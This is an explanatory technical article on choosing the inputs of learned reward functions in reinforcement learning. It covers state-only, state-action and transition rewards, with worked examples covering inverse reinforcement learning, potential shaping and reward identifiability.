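# Choosing the inputs of a learned reward function: state, action and next state

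## Learned reward functions and their three possible inputs

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step of the agent's behaviour. For many tasks, a good reward function is too hard to write by hand, so engineers fit a learned reward function to data about what people do or prefer. They must first choose whether its input is only the situation the agent is in (the state), or also the action the agent takes there, or also the situation that results (the next state). This choice limits which goals the function can express. It also affects how much of the function the data can determine, and whether the function is still useful in an environment that works differently.

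### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment. In state s the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s'. The dynamics are the probabilities P(s'|s,a) of each next state, given the present state and action. They don't depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" refers to. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies a reward by γ once for every step it has to wait, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of the same reward now.

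A world with two states, 0 and 1, is enough to show how the parts work. In either state the agent can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. A step earns a reward of 1 if it begins in state 1 and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for every state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the way, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy after that. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the key-concepts chapter of an online introduction to the field, explains the Bellman equation that ties these quantities together: the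 value of a starting point is the reward expected there plus the value of wherever the agent lands next. With the discount written in,

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over the next states s'.

In the two-state world, the best policy moves to state 1 and stays there. From state 1 it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From state 0 it earns nothing on the first step and then 10 discounted by one step, so V(0) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Staying in state 0 for one extra step gives Q(0,stay) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is 0.9 less than Q(0,switch) = 9.

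### Why engineers learn a reward, and from what

The reward here was easy to state, but on real tasks it rarely is. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a crowded freeway. A designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic beside it and −1 for an action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind. Each gap needs its own term, and the terms have to be weighted against each other. Some things also have no obvious price. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats an older complaint about having to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

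This problem persists in recent work. HumanoidBench is a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, each with its own built-in reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of that reward, and that raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. The study was small, and two of the researchers did the rating. But the researchers also scripted two policies that scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards and rocking in place, so the fault lies in the reward rather than a quirk of training.

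Language models now also write reward code and revise it after a trial run. This helps, but less than one might hope. In the same study, no method was consistently both successful and natural on HumanoidBench or on Assistax, a suite of simulated care tasks. One Assistax policy for scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the objective and asked it for a reward function. The result often matched the true objective no better than with no description. Fitting the reward to preferences worked much better in their three test domains (pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and highway driving).

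The data for a learned reward come mostly from two sources, demonstrations and comparisons.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, assuming that the expert is pursuing that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for MDPs. In a well-known early application, engineers recovered a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Economists had already worked on the same problem under another name, for instance to infer what workers value from the job offers they accept. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) points out that the log in all these cases holds states, actions and next states, but no rewards. The reward has to be inferred from the expert's choices alone, which leave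 part of it undetermined.

Russell argues, and Arora and Doshi repeat, that learning a reward has an advantage over the simpler approach of copying the expert's behaviour: even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the goal behind it stays the same. A learned reward may not remain as valid after the change as the true goal does, and its inputs greatly affect whether it does.

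Demonstrations have practical limits too. Nobody can easily show a robot with many joints and a very inhuman body how to move. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore asked people only to recognise good behaviour. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A neural network learned a reward from their answers, on the assumption that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

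exp(total reward of clip 1) / [exp(total reward of clip 1) + exp(total reward of clip 2)].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings. In the two-state world, take one clip of two steps in state 1 and another of two steps in state 0. Their rewards total 2 and 0, and the model predicts that a person picks the first clip with probability 0.88. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. In their experiments with human feedback, people spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback.

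The basic procedure has stayed the same since 2017. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes the same loop of sampling new comparisons, fitting the reward and training the policy on it, and notes its use in turning language models into chat systems. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists other kinds of feedback: ratings, preferences with a stated strength, and a running score that a person gives while watching.

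A comparison concerns the sum of rewards within a clip, while a demonstration concerns Q-values, which combine the reward of one step with what the expert expects to happen afterwards.

### The three forms

Whatever the data, the function has to have one of these forms:

| Form | What it scores | Entries in a table | With 16 states and 4 actions | In the two-state world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward, R(s) | the current state | states | 16 | 2 |
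| State-action reward, R(s,a) | the state and the action taken in it | states × actions | 64 | 4 |
| Transition reward, R(s,a,s') | the state, the action and the state that followed | states × actions × states | 1,024 | 8 |

For finite sets of states S and actions A, a state reward R(s) has |S| values, a state-action reward R(s, a) has |S||A|, and a transition reward R(s, a, s′) has |S|²|A|. Each larger form includes the smaller ones as special cases, since a state-action reward need not depend on the action and a transition reward need not depend on the next state. None of the three takes history as an input, so what the agent did five steps ago affects the reward only if the current state contains some record of it.

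A table represents a reward function well only in small problems. In larger ones the reward is usually a neural network or a weighted sum of features, and neighbouring entries share parameters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, learn a transition reward with one weight for each of a small set of features. The number of table entries still shows how many reward values could in principle differ, and so how much the data or the designer's assumptions must determine. This number can be too high, because some entries may describe steps that never happen. In the two-state world, four of the eight entries do, such as the one for staying in state 0 and arriving in state 1.

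Some authors write R(s') for a reward that the agent receives on arrival, which can be confused with R(s). Hajishirzi's university slides, *Markov Decision Processes* (2019), allow "R(s) or R(s')" as simpler versions of the transition reward. Her example is a grid of 11 squares with four moves, where a full transition table has 11 × 4 × 11 = 484 entries. The reward is −0.01 for an ordinary step, −1.01 for a step onto the bad square and 0.99 for a step onto the good square. Each reward depends only on the arrival square, so 11 numbers could replace the 484. But those numbers would be R(s'), and someone who reads them as R(s) would place every reward one step late.

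The symbol r(s,a) is also ambiguous. It can mean a function with two inputs or, as in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the average of a transition reward over the next states. For an agent that maximises expected discounted return in a fixed environment, the average works as well as the original transition reward; *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) gives a short proof. But unlike a state-action reward in the strict sense, which has only s and a as inputs, the average depends on the dynamics, so its values can change when the dynamics do.

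In theory, a "state" is a complete description of the environment. In practice, the word usually means the observation, which is whatever the model receives. According to OpenAI's chapter, the literature often writes s where it should write o for observation. Christiano and colleagues do specify observations. Their robot reward takes an observation and an action, and their reward for Atari video games takes the last four observations. Four successive frames show how things are moving, so a function of them can pick up some of what the agent has just done, even though it has no action input. A single frame doesn't show speed, so no function of that frame alone can reward it. What a "state-only" reward can measure therefore depends on what the state includes.

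### The expert in the two-state world

IRL needs a model of how choices depend on the reward. An expert who always takes the best action makes an awkward model. Real experts vary, and flawless choices would reveal which action is better without revealing by how much. The common alternative is the soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

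π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), summed over all actions b.

Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm leaves

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Under this policy, the log-odds of two actions equal the difference of their Q-values. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the approach built on it the most popular formulation of IRL, and Kang's 2026 notes still start from it. Kang gives two ways to derive the policy. In the first, the expert receives a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. In the second, which comes from economics, each action carries a random shock that the observer can't see, and the expert picks the action that is best once the shocks are included. With suitable scaling, both produce identical behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

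The value of a state then becomes V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), a softened maximum that lies between the largest Q-value and that value plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

Now put this expert in the two-state world. Heading for state 1 means switching from state 0 and staying in state 1. The four Q-values are

- Q(0,stay) = 0.9 V(0)
- Q(0,switch) = 0.9 V(1)
- Q(1,stay) = 1 + 0.9 V(1)
- Q(1,switch) = 1 + 0.9 V(0)

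Both states offer the same two destinations, and the only difference is that each Q-value in state 1 is higher by 1. This raises the state's value by 1 too, so V(1) − V(0) = 1. From either state, the log-odds of heading for state 1 are then 0.9 × (V(1) − V(0)) = 0.9, and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9)) = 0.711.

The values are about 12.41 and 13.41, more than the 10 that the best policy can earn, because they include an entropy bonus. From state 0, the expert's expected reward is 6.40, and the bonus adds the other 6.01.

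The figure of 0.711 depends on two conventions, the temperature and the timing of the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) divides the Q-values by a temperature λ before the exponential, and the example has λ = 1. At λ = 0.1 the log-odds would be 9 and the expert would almost never go the wrong way. If the agent received the reward of 1 on arrival in state 1, the two states would have equal value, the log-odds would be exactly 1, and the probability would rise to 0.731.

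Suppose an engineer wants to recover the reward function from only the expert's record, in which about 71 of every 100 moves lead to state 1, whatever state they start from. The engineer must first choose the function's inputs, which determine whether there are two, four or eight numbers to find. That choice should take into account what the objective depends on, what data are available, and where the reward will have to work.

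## When the objective requires actions or next states as inputs

Some objectives concern only the states an agent reaches, while others also concern its actions or the transitions between states. To check whether a state-only reward can express an objective, a designer can start by comparing two actions.

### Two actions with the same consequences

Suppose that actions a and b, taken in state s, lead to each next state with the same probability. Then no state-only reward can make one of them better than the other. Neither can a function R(s,s') that has the next state as an input but not the action. The proof takes one line for each:

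- With R(s): Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') = R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,b) V(s') = Q(s,b)
- With R(s,s'): Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,s') + γV(s')] = Σ P(s'|s,b) [R(s,s') + γV(s')] = Q(s,b)

These formulas depend on the action only through P, which is the same for both actions. V can be the value of any policy, so the result also holds for the soft-optimal expert.

Suppose state 0 of the two-state world means that a box is off its goal, and state 1 means that it is on it. In state 0, the switching action is a gentle push, and the agent also has a violent push that moves the box just as reliably. Under the state-only reward both pushes are worth 9, so an agent that maximises reward has no reason to be gentle, and a soft-optimal expert uses both equally often. A state-action reward can subtract 0.5 for the violent push. This lowers the violent push's value to 8.5, and the expert then chooses the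 gentle push exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 times as often as the violent one.

The problem remains when the two pushes have slightly different results, as real pushes almost always do. If the gentle push fails 2% of the time, it is worth 8.982 under the state-only reward, against 9 for the violent push, so the agent always pushes violently. To reverse this with R(s) alone, the designer would have to make state 0 worth more than state 1, and then the agent would have no reason to push the box onto the goal. If violent pushes leave dents and the state includes them, R(s) can penalise the dents, but it still can't penalise force that leaves no mark.

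A reward function needs the action as an input to distinguish two actions with the same consequences, but R(s) can also be insufficient when the consequences differ. Suppose that every switch in the original two-state world wears out a motor, so the agent should stay where it is. With a state-only reward, staying beats switching in state 0 only if V(0) > V(1), and in state 1 only if V(1) > V(0), which can't both be true. A reward of −1 for the action "switch" solves the problem, and so does a reward of −1 whenever s' differs from s.

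### Costs that belong to the action

Many simulated robots pay for the force they use. HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot in the Gymnasium library of test environments, moves by applying torques to six joints. With the default settings, the documentation page Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* gives the reward as

reward = (x after the action − x before it) / 0.05 − 0.1 × (sum of the six squared torques),

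where x is the robot's position and 0.05 is the time between actions. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the second term, the control cost, is at most 0.6 per step. The robot earns that back by moving 3 centimetres forward. Because of the squares, one hard effort costs more than two mild ones: full torque on one joint costs 0.1, and half torque on each of two joints costs 0.05 in total.

The distance term depends on the states before and after the step, and the control cost depends on the action, so this reward needs all three inputs. MO-Gymnasium's *mo halfcheetah*, a version of the environment for multi-objective research, returns the two terms separately, and weighting them by 1.0 and 0.1 restores the original reward. By default the observation leaves out x, so a reward model given only observations can't compute the distance moved and has to use the forward velocity, which the observation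 includes.

Fuel is a similar case. The lander in Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* loses 0.3 points for every frame in which its main engine fires and 0.03 for every frame in which a side engine fires. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* labels these penalties "fuel cost", although the lander's fuel is infinite. The eight numbers in its state describe position, motion, tilt and contact with the ground, so two landings can end in the same state after very different amounts of firing. The penalty is large enough to matter, since 333 frames of the main engine cancel the 100-point bonus for a safe landing.

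A reward that depends only on a driver's location can't favour a free road over a toll road if both take the driver to the same town in the same time. A state-based reward could favour the free road if the state also included the driver's bank balance.

A blood test doesn't alter the disease, but it alters what the doctor knows, and a complete state for this decision includes that knowledge. A state-only reward can therefore capture the benefit of the test, which comes from better treatment later. But if two laboratories offer equally accurate tests for $20 and $200, the patient and the doctor are in the same position after either test, so the reward needs the action as an input to favour the cheaper one.

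A designer may prefer to cap such a cost rather than subtract it from the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses a standard framework in which the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected discounted total of each safety cost below a threshold. With a cap on force, the designer wouldn't have to decide how much reward to deduct for a violent push. The action would still be needed as an input, because the safety costs in this framework are functions of state and action.

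### Objectives that need only the state

Many objectives need no action term. In Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, an agent crosses a grid of ice and holes and earns 1 for reaching the goal tile and 0 for reaching any other, whichever action took it there. The reward depends only on the state the agent enters, so it has the form R(s'). A designer can replace it with R(s) as long as the return still includes the final state's reward. The new return is γ times the old one plus the reward of the starting state, which no policy can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

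A reward for staying upright can be even simpler. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a cart balances a pole, and the episode ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far to one side. By default, the agent earns 1 on every step, whatever the state or action. This works because falling over ends the episode, so the agent earns no more reward. If the simulation continued after the fall, a constant reward would be useless, and the designer would have to make the reward depend on the pole's angle.

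For keeping a temperature, Sinergym's *Rewards*, from the documentation of a toolkit for controlling buildings, gives a penalty proportional to

|T − upper limit| + |T − lower limit|,

where T is the indoor temperature. For a comfort range of 20 to 24 degrees this sum is 4 anywhere inside the range and grows by 2 for each degree outside it. The full reward also includes a penalty on power consumption. Consumption follows from what the agent does with the heating and cooling, so one might expect the action to be an input here. But Sinergym's reward functions read consumption from the observation. The action's cost has left a trace in the state, and the reward can use the trace.

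A battery level can serve the same purpose. Suppose a robot never recharges, its task has no fixed end, and it should lose 1 point of reward for each unit of charge it uses. At γ = 0.9, a state-only reward of 1/9 for each unit still in the battery has exactly this effect. A unit used now is missing from every later state, which lowers the discounted return by 1/9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1/9 × 9 = 1. If a violent push drains more charge than a gentle one, the two pushes no longer lead to the same next state, and R(s) can assign them different rewards.

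This depends on the environment. If the robot can recharge, the same reward also rewards it for every unit of charge it restores, which the designer may not have intended. A meter of energy used that only counts upwards would avoid this. If the reward model doesn't receive the battery level, the action input is needed after all. In a learned reward, leaving out something the expert was trying to avoid can also distort the values fitted to the states.

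### Next states and the cliff edge

An agent walks along the edge of a cliff. Each step has a probability of 0.1 of ending in a fall, and a fall costs 10. A transition reward can hold this directly, as −10 for the step if the agent falls and 0 if it doesn't. A state-action reward has to score the step without knowing how it turned out, so it can only hold the average:

r(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) R(s,a,s') = 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.

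The Bellman equation shows why this average is good enough for choosing actions as long as the dynamics stay the same:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')] = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The next state's reward is now included in r. Every policy has the same Q-values under both functions, so the same policies are optimal. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offers the intuition that the agent can influence what happens only through its action, so it needs only the expected reward of each action to decide.

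Then it rains, and the probability of a fall rises to 0.3. The correct average reward for the edge is now −3, but a stored r(s,a) is still −1. If the agent can also take a safe detour with a reward of −2, it will choose the edge using the old value, when it should take the detour. The transition reward needs no change, because a fall still has a reward of −10 and averaging with the new probabilities gives −3.

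A state-only reward could assign the −10 for a fall to the bottom of the cliff if that were its own state, but some environments don't have such a state. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a player crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares with a cliff along the bottom row. An ordinary step has a reward of −1. A step into the cliff has a reward of −100 and returns the player to the start. The cliff squares aren't states, so a state-only reward can't distinguish a player who has just fallen from one who is beginning an episode, because both are at the start.

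The environment also has a slippery version. In EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the player moves in the intended direction or in one of the two directions at right angles to it, each with probability 1/3. Without slipping, the reward for moving right along the row above the cliff is −1 per step. With slipping, the average reward is (−1 − 1 − 100)/3 = −34, even though the reward is still −1 for a safe step and −100 for a fall.

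On dry ground, two actions from the start square of this grid lead to the same next state but earn different rewards. A step left runs into the edge of the grid and leaves the player at the start, for −1. A step right goes over the cliff and returns the player to the start, for −100. A reward function can give both rewards only if it takes the action as an input. On slippery ground, even state, action and next state together are not enough. A player who tries to step right may fall, or may slip downwards against the edge of the grid, and either way ends up at the start. All three inputs are the same in both cases, so R(s,a,s') can give only the average of −100 and −1, which is −50.5. Recording the fall in the state would fix this.

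The transition reward also has a weakness of its own, which is that many different ones share the same average. At a fall probability of 0.1, each of these gives −1:

| Reward for a fall | Reward for a safe step | Average at 0.1 | Average at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1.11 | −1 | −0.78 |

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a change from one such reward to another S'-redistribution. It proves that two transition rewards have the same Q-function for a given policy exactly when they differ in this way. The reward for transitions that never happen can be anything. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the same operation relative to a given transition function, and as the last column shows,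 the equivalence can fail under a different one. A transition reward therefore stays correct after the rain only if its value for each outcome is correct. A designer who knows how bad a fall is can specify that value directly, but a learner's data may determine only the average across outcomes.

### Moving the extra inputs into the state

In theory, a reward function never needs actions or next states as inputs, because any transition reward can be rewritten as a state-only reward if the state contains enough information. In aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, from the online exercises for Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, students convert R(s,a,s') to R(s,a) and then to R(s), while keeping the optimal policies the same.

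One way to reward a switch between states with a state-only reward is to record the last step in the state. The agent is then "in state 1, having switched from state 0", and the reward for switching belongs to that state. The agent collects this reward one step later, so the designer divides it by γ to offset the extra discounting. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 becomes about 1.11.

The number of states this takes depends on the reward's inputs. If the reward depends only on the action, as a torque penalty does, adding the last action to the state is enough, and an environment with 16 states and 4 actions grows to 64 states. A reward that depends on the whole transition needs up to 1,024 states, plus the starting states, which have no previous step. The state-only reward table is then at least as long as the transition table it replaces. Other tables grow too, and the Q-table goes from 64 entries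 to more than 4,000. Many of the new states behave identically from then on, but an algorithm that doesn't use this fact has to learn about each one separately.

*Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (Busa, 2017) works through another construction, which adds an intermediate state for every transition. The agent acts, lands in the intermediate state, collects the reward there, and then takes the only available action, which leads to the real next state. Each original step is now two steps, so the discount for each is √γ, about 0.949 in the example, and the designer divides the reward by the same number. With 16 states and 4 actions, this makes 16 + 1,024 = 1,040 states. A state-action reward needs only one intermediate state for each pair of state and action, for a total of 16 + 64 = 80 states.

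Skalse and colleagues point out that, because such conversions exist, the choice of inputs usually matters little when someone is writing down a task. They add that it may matter when someone is learning a reward, since the data may lack the extra parts of the state. For example, a video of a person pushing a box shows where the box went but gives little information about how hard the person pushed. An engineer who fits a state-only reward to the video is assuming that force doesn't matter, which may be true, but the video is poor evidence for it.

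### A limit on all three forms

Some objectives cannot be expressed with R(s), R(s,a) or R(s,a,s'). Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. No Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, makes the acceptable policies optimal and the others suboptimal.

Suppose that the agent visits both states and that some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then a and b are both best choices in each state, because one acceptable policy uses a there and the other uses b. A policy that chooses a in both states is therefore optimal too. In the two-state world, the objective amounts to having the agent end up and remain in the same state wherever it starts, with either state allowed. Any reward that makes both versions of this behavior optimal also makes it optimal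 to always stay put or to always switch states.

A Markov reward scores one step at a time, whereas this objective links the choice in one state to the choice in another. For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid when the state is only the agent's position. To check how common such cases are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward could single out each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

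Their criterion is strict because it requires all acceptable policies to have exactly equal value. A looser criterion lets their values differ as long as each is higher than the value of every unacceptable policy. For example, "don't choose b in both states" fails the strict criterion but meets the looser one if b has a lower reward than a in each state. For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm can also search for one reward that works in several environments, but this search may fail even if each environment has a suitable reward of its own.

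Enlarging the state helps here too. Once the state includes the last action, a reward of 1 for repeating it expresses "always move in the same direction". Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the states unchanged and uses several rewards instead of one. For Abel and colleagues' example, one reward counts the uses of b, a second counts them negatively, and a policy is acceptable if both totals stay above set limits. These limits require the discounted number of uses of b to lie between 2 and 8. At γ = 0.9, that number is 0 for a policy that never chooses b and 10 for one that always does, while the two acceptable policies fall within the limits.

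## What demonstrations reveal about each form

Even unlimited demonstrations of an expert's behaviour in one environment do not fully determine the reward function, and how much remains undetermined depends on the function's inputs.

From an endless record of demonstrations, an engineer can count how often the expert chooses each action in each state, which gives the policy π(a|s), and how often each action leads to each next state, which gives the dynamics. A soft-optimal expert takes every action with positive probability. If it can also get from any state to any other, every state-action pair appears infinitely often, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out. Rewards for states the expert never reaches stay unknown under all three forms. If the engineer has the exact policy and dynamics, and also knows the discount and the temperature, the remaining problem is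 algebraic.

### Potential shaping

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping turns a reward R into

R₂(s,a) = R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s').

Potential shaping adds the potential of the current state, Φ(s), to the reward and subtracts the discounted potential of the next state, γΦ(s'). Over a whole run these terms cancel, because the discounted reward from each step adds back the potential subtracted on the step before. Only the potential of the starting state is left, and no policy can change that. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 with the opposite signs, which makes no difference because Φ can be negative.

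Kang proves the same for the soft-optimal expert by guessing the new Q-values and checking them. The guess is Q₂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s). If every Q-value in a state rises by Φ(s), so does their softened maximum, which makes V₂(s) = V(s) + Φ(s). Putting this into the Bellman equation gives

R₂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V₂(s')
= R(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) [V(s') + Φ(s')]
= Q(s,a) + Φ(s).

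The guess satisfies the equation, which has only one solution, so the guess is that solution. All Q-values in a state shift by the same amount, so their differences, and therefore the policy, are unchanged.

In the two-state world with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 1, leaving state 1 now earns 2, while staying there earns 1.1. The expert still stays with probability 0.711, because state 1 is now worth 2 more than state 0, which makes the log-odds of staying 1.1 − 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.9.

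### Why no other state-action reward fits

Conversely, two state-action rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for their own version of the model. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved it for IRL in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

The proof is short. For a soft-optimal expert, log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

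R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

If two rewards R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the log π terms and leaves a shaping term with Φ = V₁ − V₂.

The formula also generates every reward that fits. The engineer can choose any function V, and the formula returns the one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal and V is its value function. The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward log π(a|s) itself. Here are three state-action rewards that all produce the expert of the two-state world:

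| Reward | Stay in 0 | Switch from 0 | Stay in 1 | Switch from 1 | V(0) | V(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12.41 | 13.41 |
| Shaped with Φ(1) = 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 12.41 | 14.41 |
| log π(a\|s) | −1.241 | −0.341 | −0.341 | −1.241 | 0 | 0 |

With log π as the reward, the agent receives −0.341 for heading to state 1 and −1.241 for heading to state 0, wherever it starts, so neither state is better to be in than the other. The reward now reflects only how likely the expert is to choose each action. An agent can follow it without planning ahead, because the reward for the current step already includes everything the expert expected from the future.

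Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's and used its score as the agent's reward. They showed that with an unrestricted state-action score, the ideal result is log π, which is also the expert's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s). They tested their method on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in state 0. The method recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward was state-only, but recovered a shaped advantage when it also depended on the action. Both rewards fit the expert, and the difference between them starts to matter when the dynamics change.

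According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, many maximum-entropy IRL methods make a related assumption by treating the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that the expert is myopic.

Recent work has extended the theorem without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for tasks of fixed length with very general, possibly continuous, states and actions. In this version, the reward can also vary freely on state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of visiting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that shaping leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, and adds a normalisation that picks one reward from the family. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis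 of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, pick one by least squares and describe it as a canonical representative of the rewards that fit. Such rules make the answer unique and repeatable, but the data give no reason to think that they pick the expert's own reward.

The theorem also depends on the model of the expert. If the expert always takes the single best action, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others explains the whole record, but so does a reward of 1 for that action and −1,000 for all others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that even for experts who vary their choices, shaping can fail to account for all the ambiguity if the bonus for variety isn't entropy. Under some other bonuses, the expert never takes poor actions, so the record only puts an upper limit on the rewards for those actions.

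Safety limits have a similar effect. The box-pushing expert might be gentle only because a rule caps the total force. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, under mild conditions, such an expert behaves exactly like one with no cap whose reward includes a suitable penalty on force. We therefore can't tell from the demonstrations whether the expert dislikes force or is obeying the rule.

### Counting equations and unknowns

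*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* explains the result for R(s,a) by counting. The reward has |S||A| unknown values. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only |A| − 1 independent log-odds per state, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total. This leaves |S| free values, which are the potentials, one for each state.

With 16 states and 4 actions, there are 64 unknown rewards and 48 observed log-odds, so 16 dimensions stay free. A fifth action would add 16 unknowns and 16 log-odds, which would still leave 16 dimensions free. One of these is harmless, because a potential that is the same in every state only adds a constant to the reward. The other 15 change how the rewards of different steps compare.

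A state-only reward has just 16 unknowns for the same 48 numbers. Since R(s) cancels between two actions in the same state, each log-odds gives an equation for the values alone:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] V(s').

In the two-state world, the expert in state 0 prefers switching by log-odds of 0.9, so 0.9 × (V(1) − V(0)) = 0.9 and the values differ by 1. The formula for the reward, applied to the action that leads to state 1, then gives

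- R(0) = −0.341 + V(0) − 0.9 V(1)
- R(1) = −0.341 + V(1) − 0.9 V(1)

and therefore R(1) − R(0) = V(1) − V(0) = 1. Every state-only reward that fits the expert has a gap of exactly 1 between the states. Only the common level is open. The figure does rely on the assumed discount and temperature: an engineer who wrongly assumed γ = 0.5 would get a gap of 1.8 from the same record.

The choices in state 1 give a second equation, which agrees with the first here but might not have. If the expert had stayed in state 1 with probability 0.9 while still switching from state 0 with probability 0.711, the choices in state 1 would require a value gap of 2.44 and those in state 0 a gap of 1. No state-only reward could fit both, so a perfect fit is some evidence for a state-only reward. It is no evidence for a state-action reward, because log π fits any policy that gives every action some probability.

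The count for R(s,a) assumes a task that never ends. A known deadline adds information if the reward function stays the same, because the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches. On the last step there is no future, so the log-odds equal differences in immediate reward. In the two-state world, an expert with the true reward would choose at random on that step. One step earlier it would head for state 1 with log-odds of 0.9, and the change between the two steps shows how much more the final step is worth in state 1. Together, the choices on these two steps determine the state-action reward up to a constant. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* proves this for known final rewards and sufficiently varied dynamics. The engineer also needs many complete episodes, since each one includes the last step only once.

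### When demonstrations determine a state-only reward

Having more equations than unknowns isn't enough, since some equations may repeat others. The exact condition follows from potential shaping. Suppose that two state-only rewards fit the same expert. They differ by

Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s'),

and since neither reward depends on the action, this can't either. So in every state, all actions must lead to the same expected potential. If only constant potentials have this property, demonstrations determine R(s) up to a constant.

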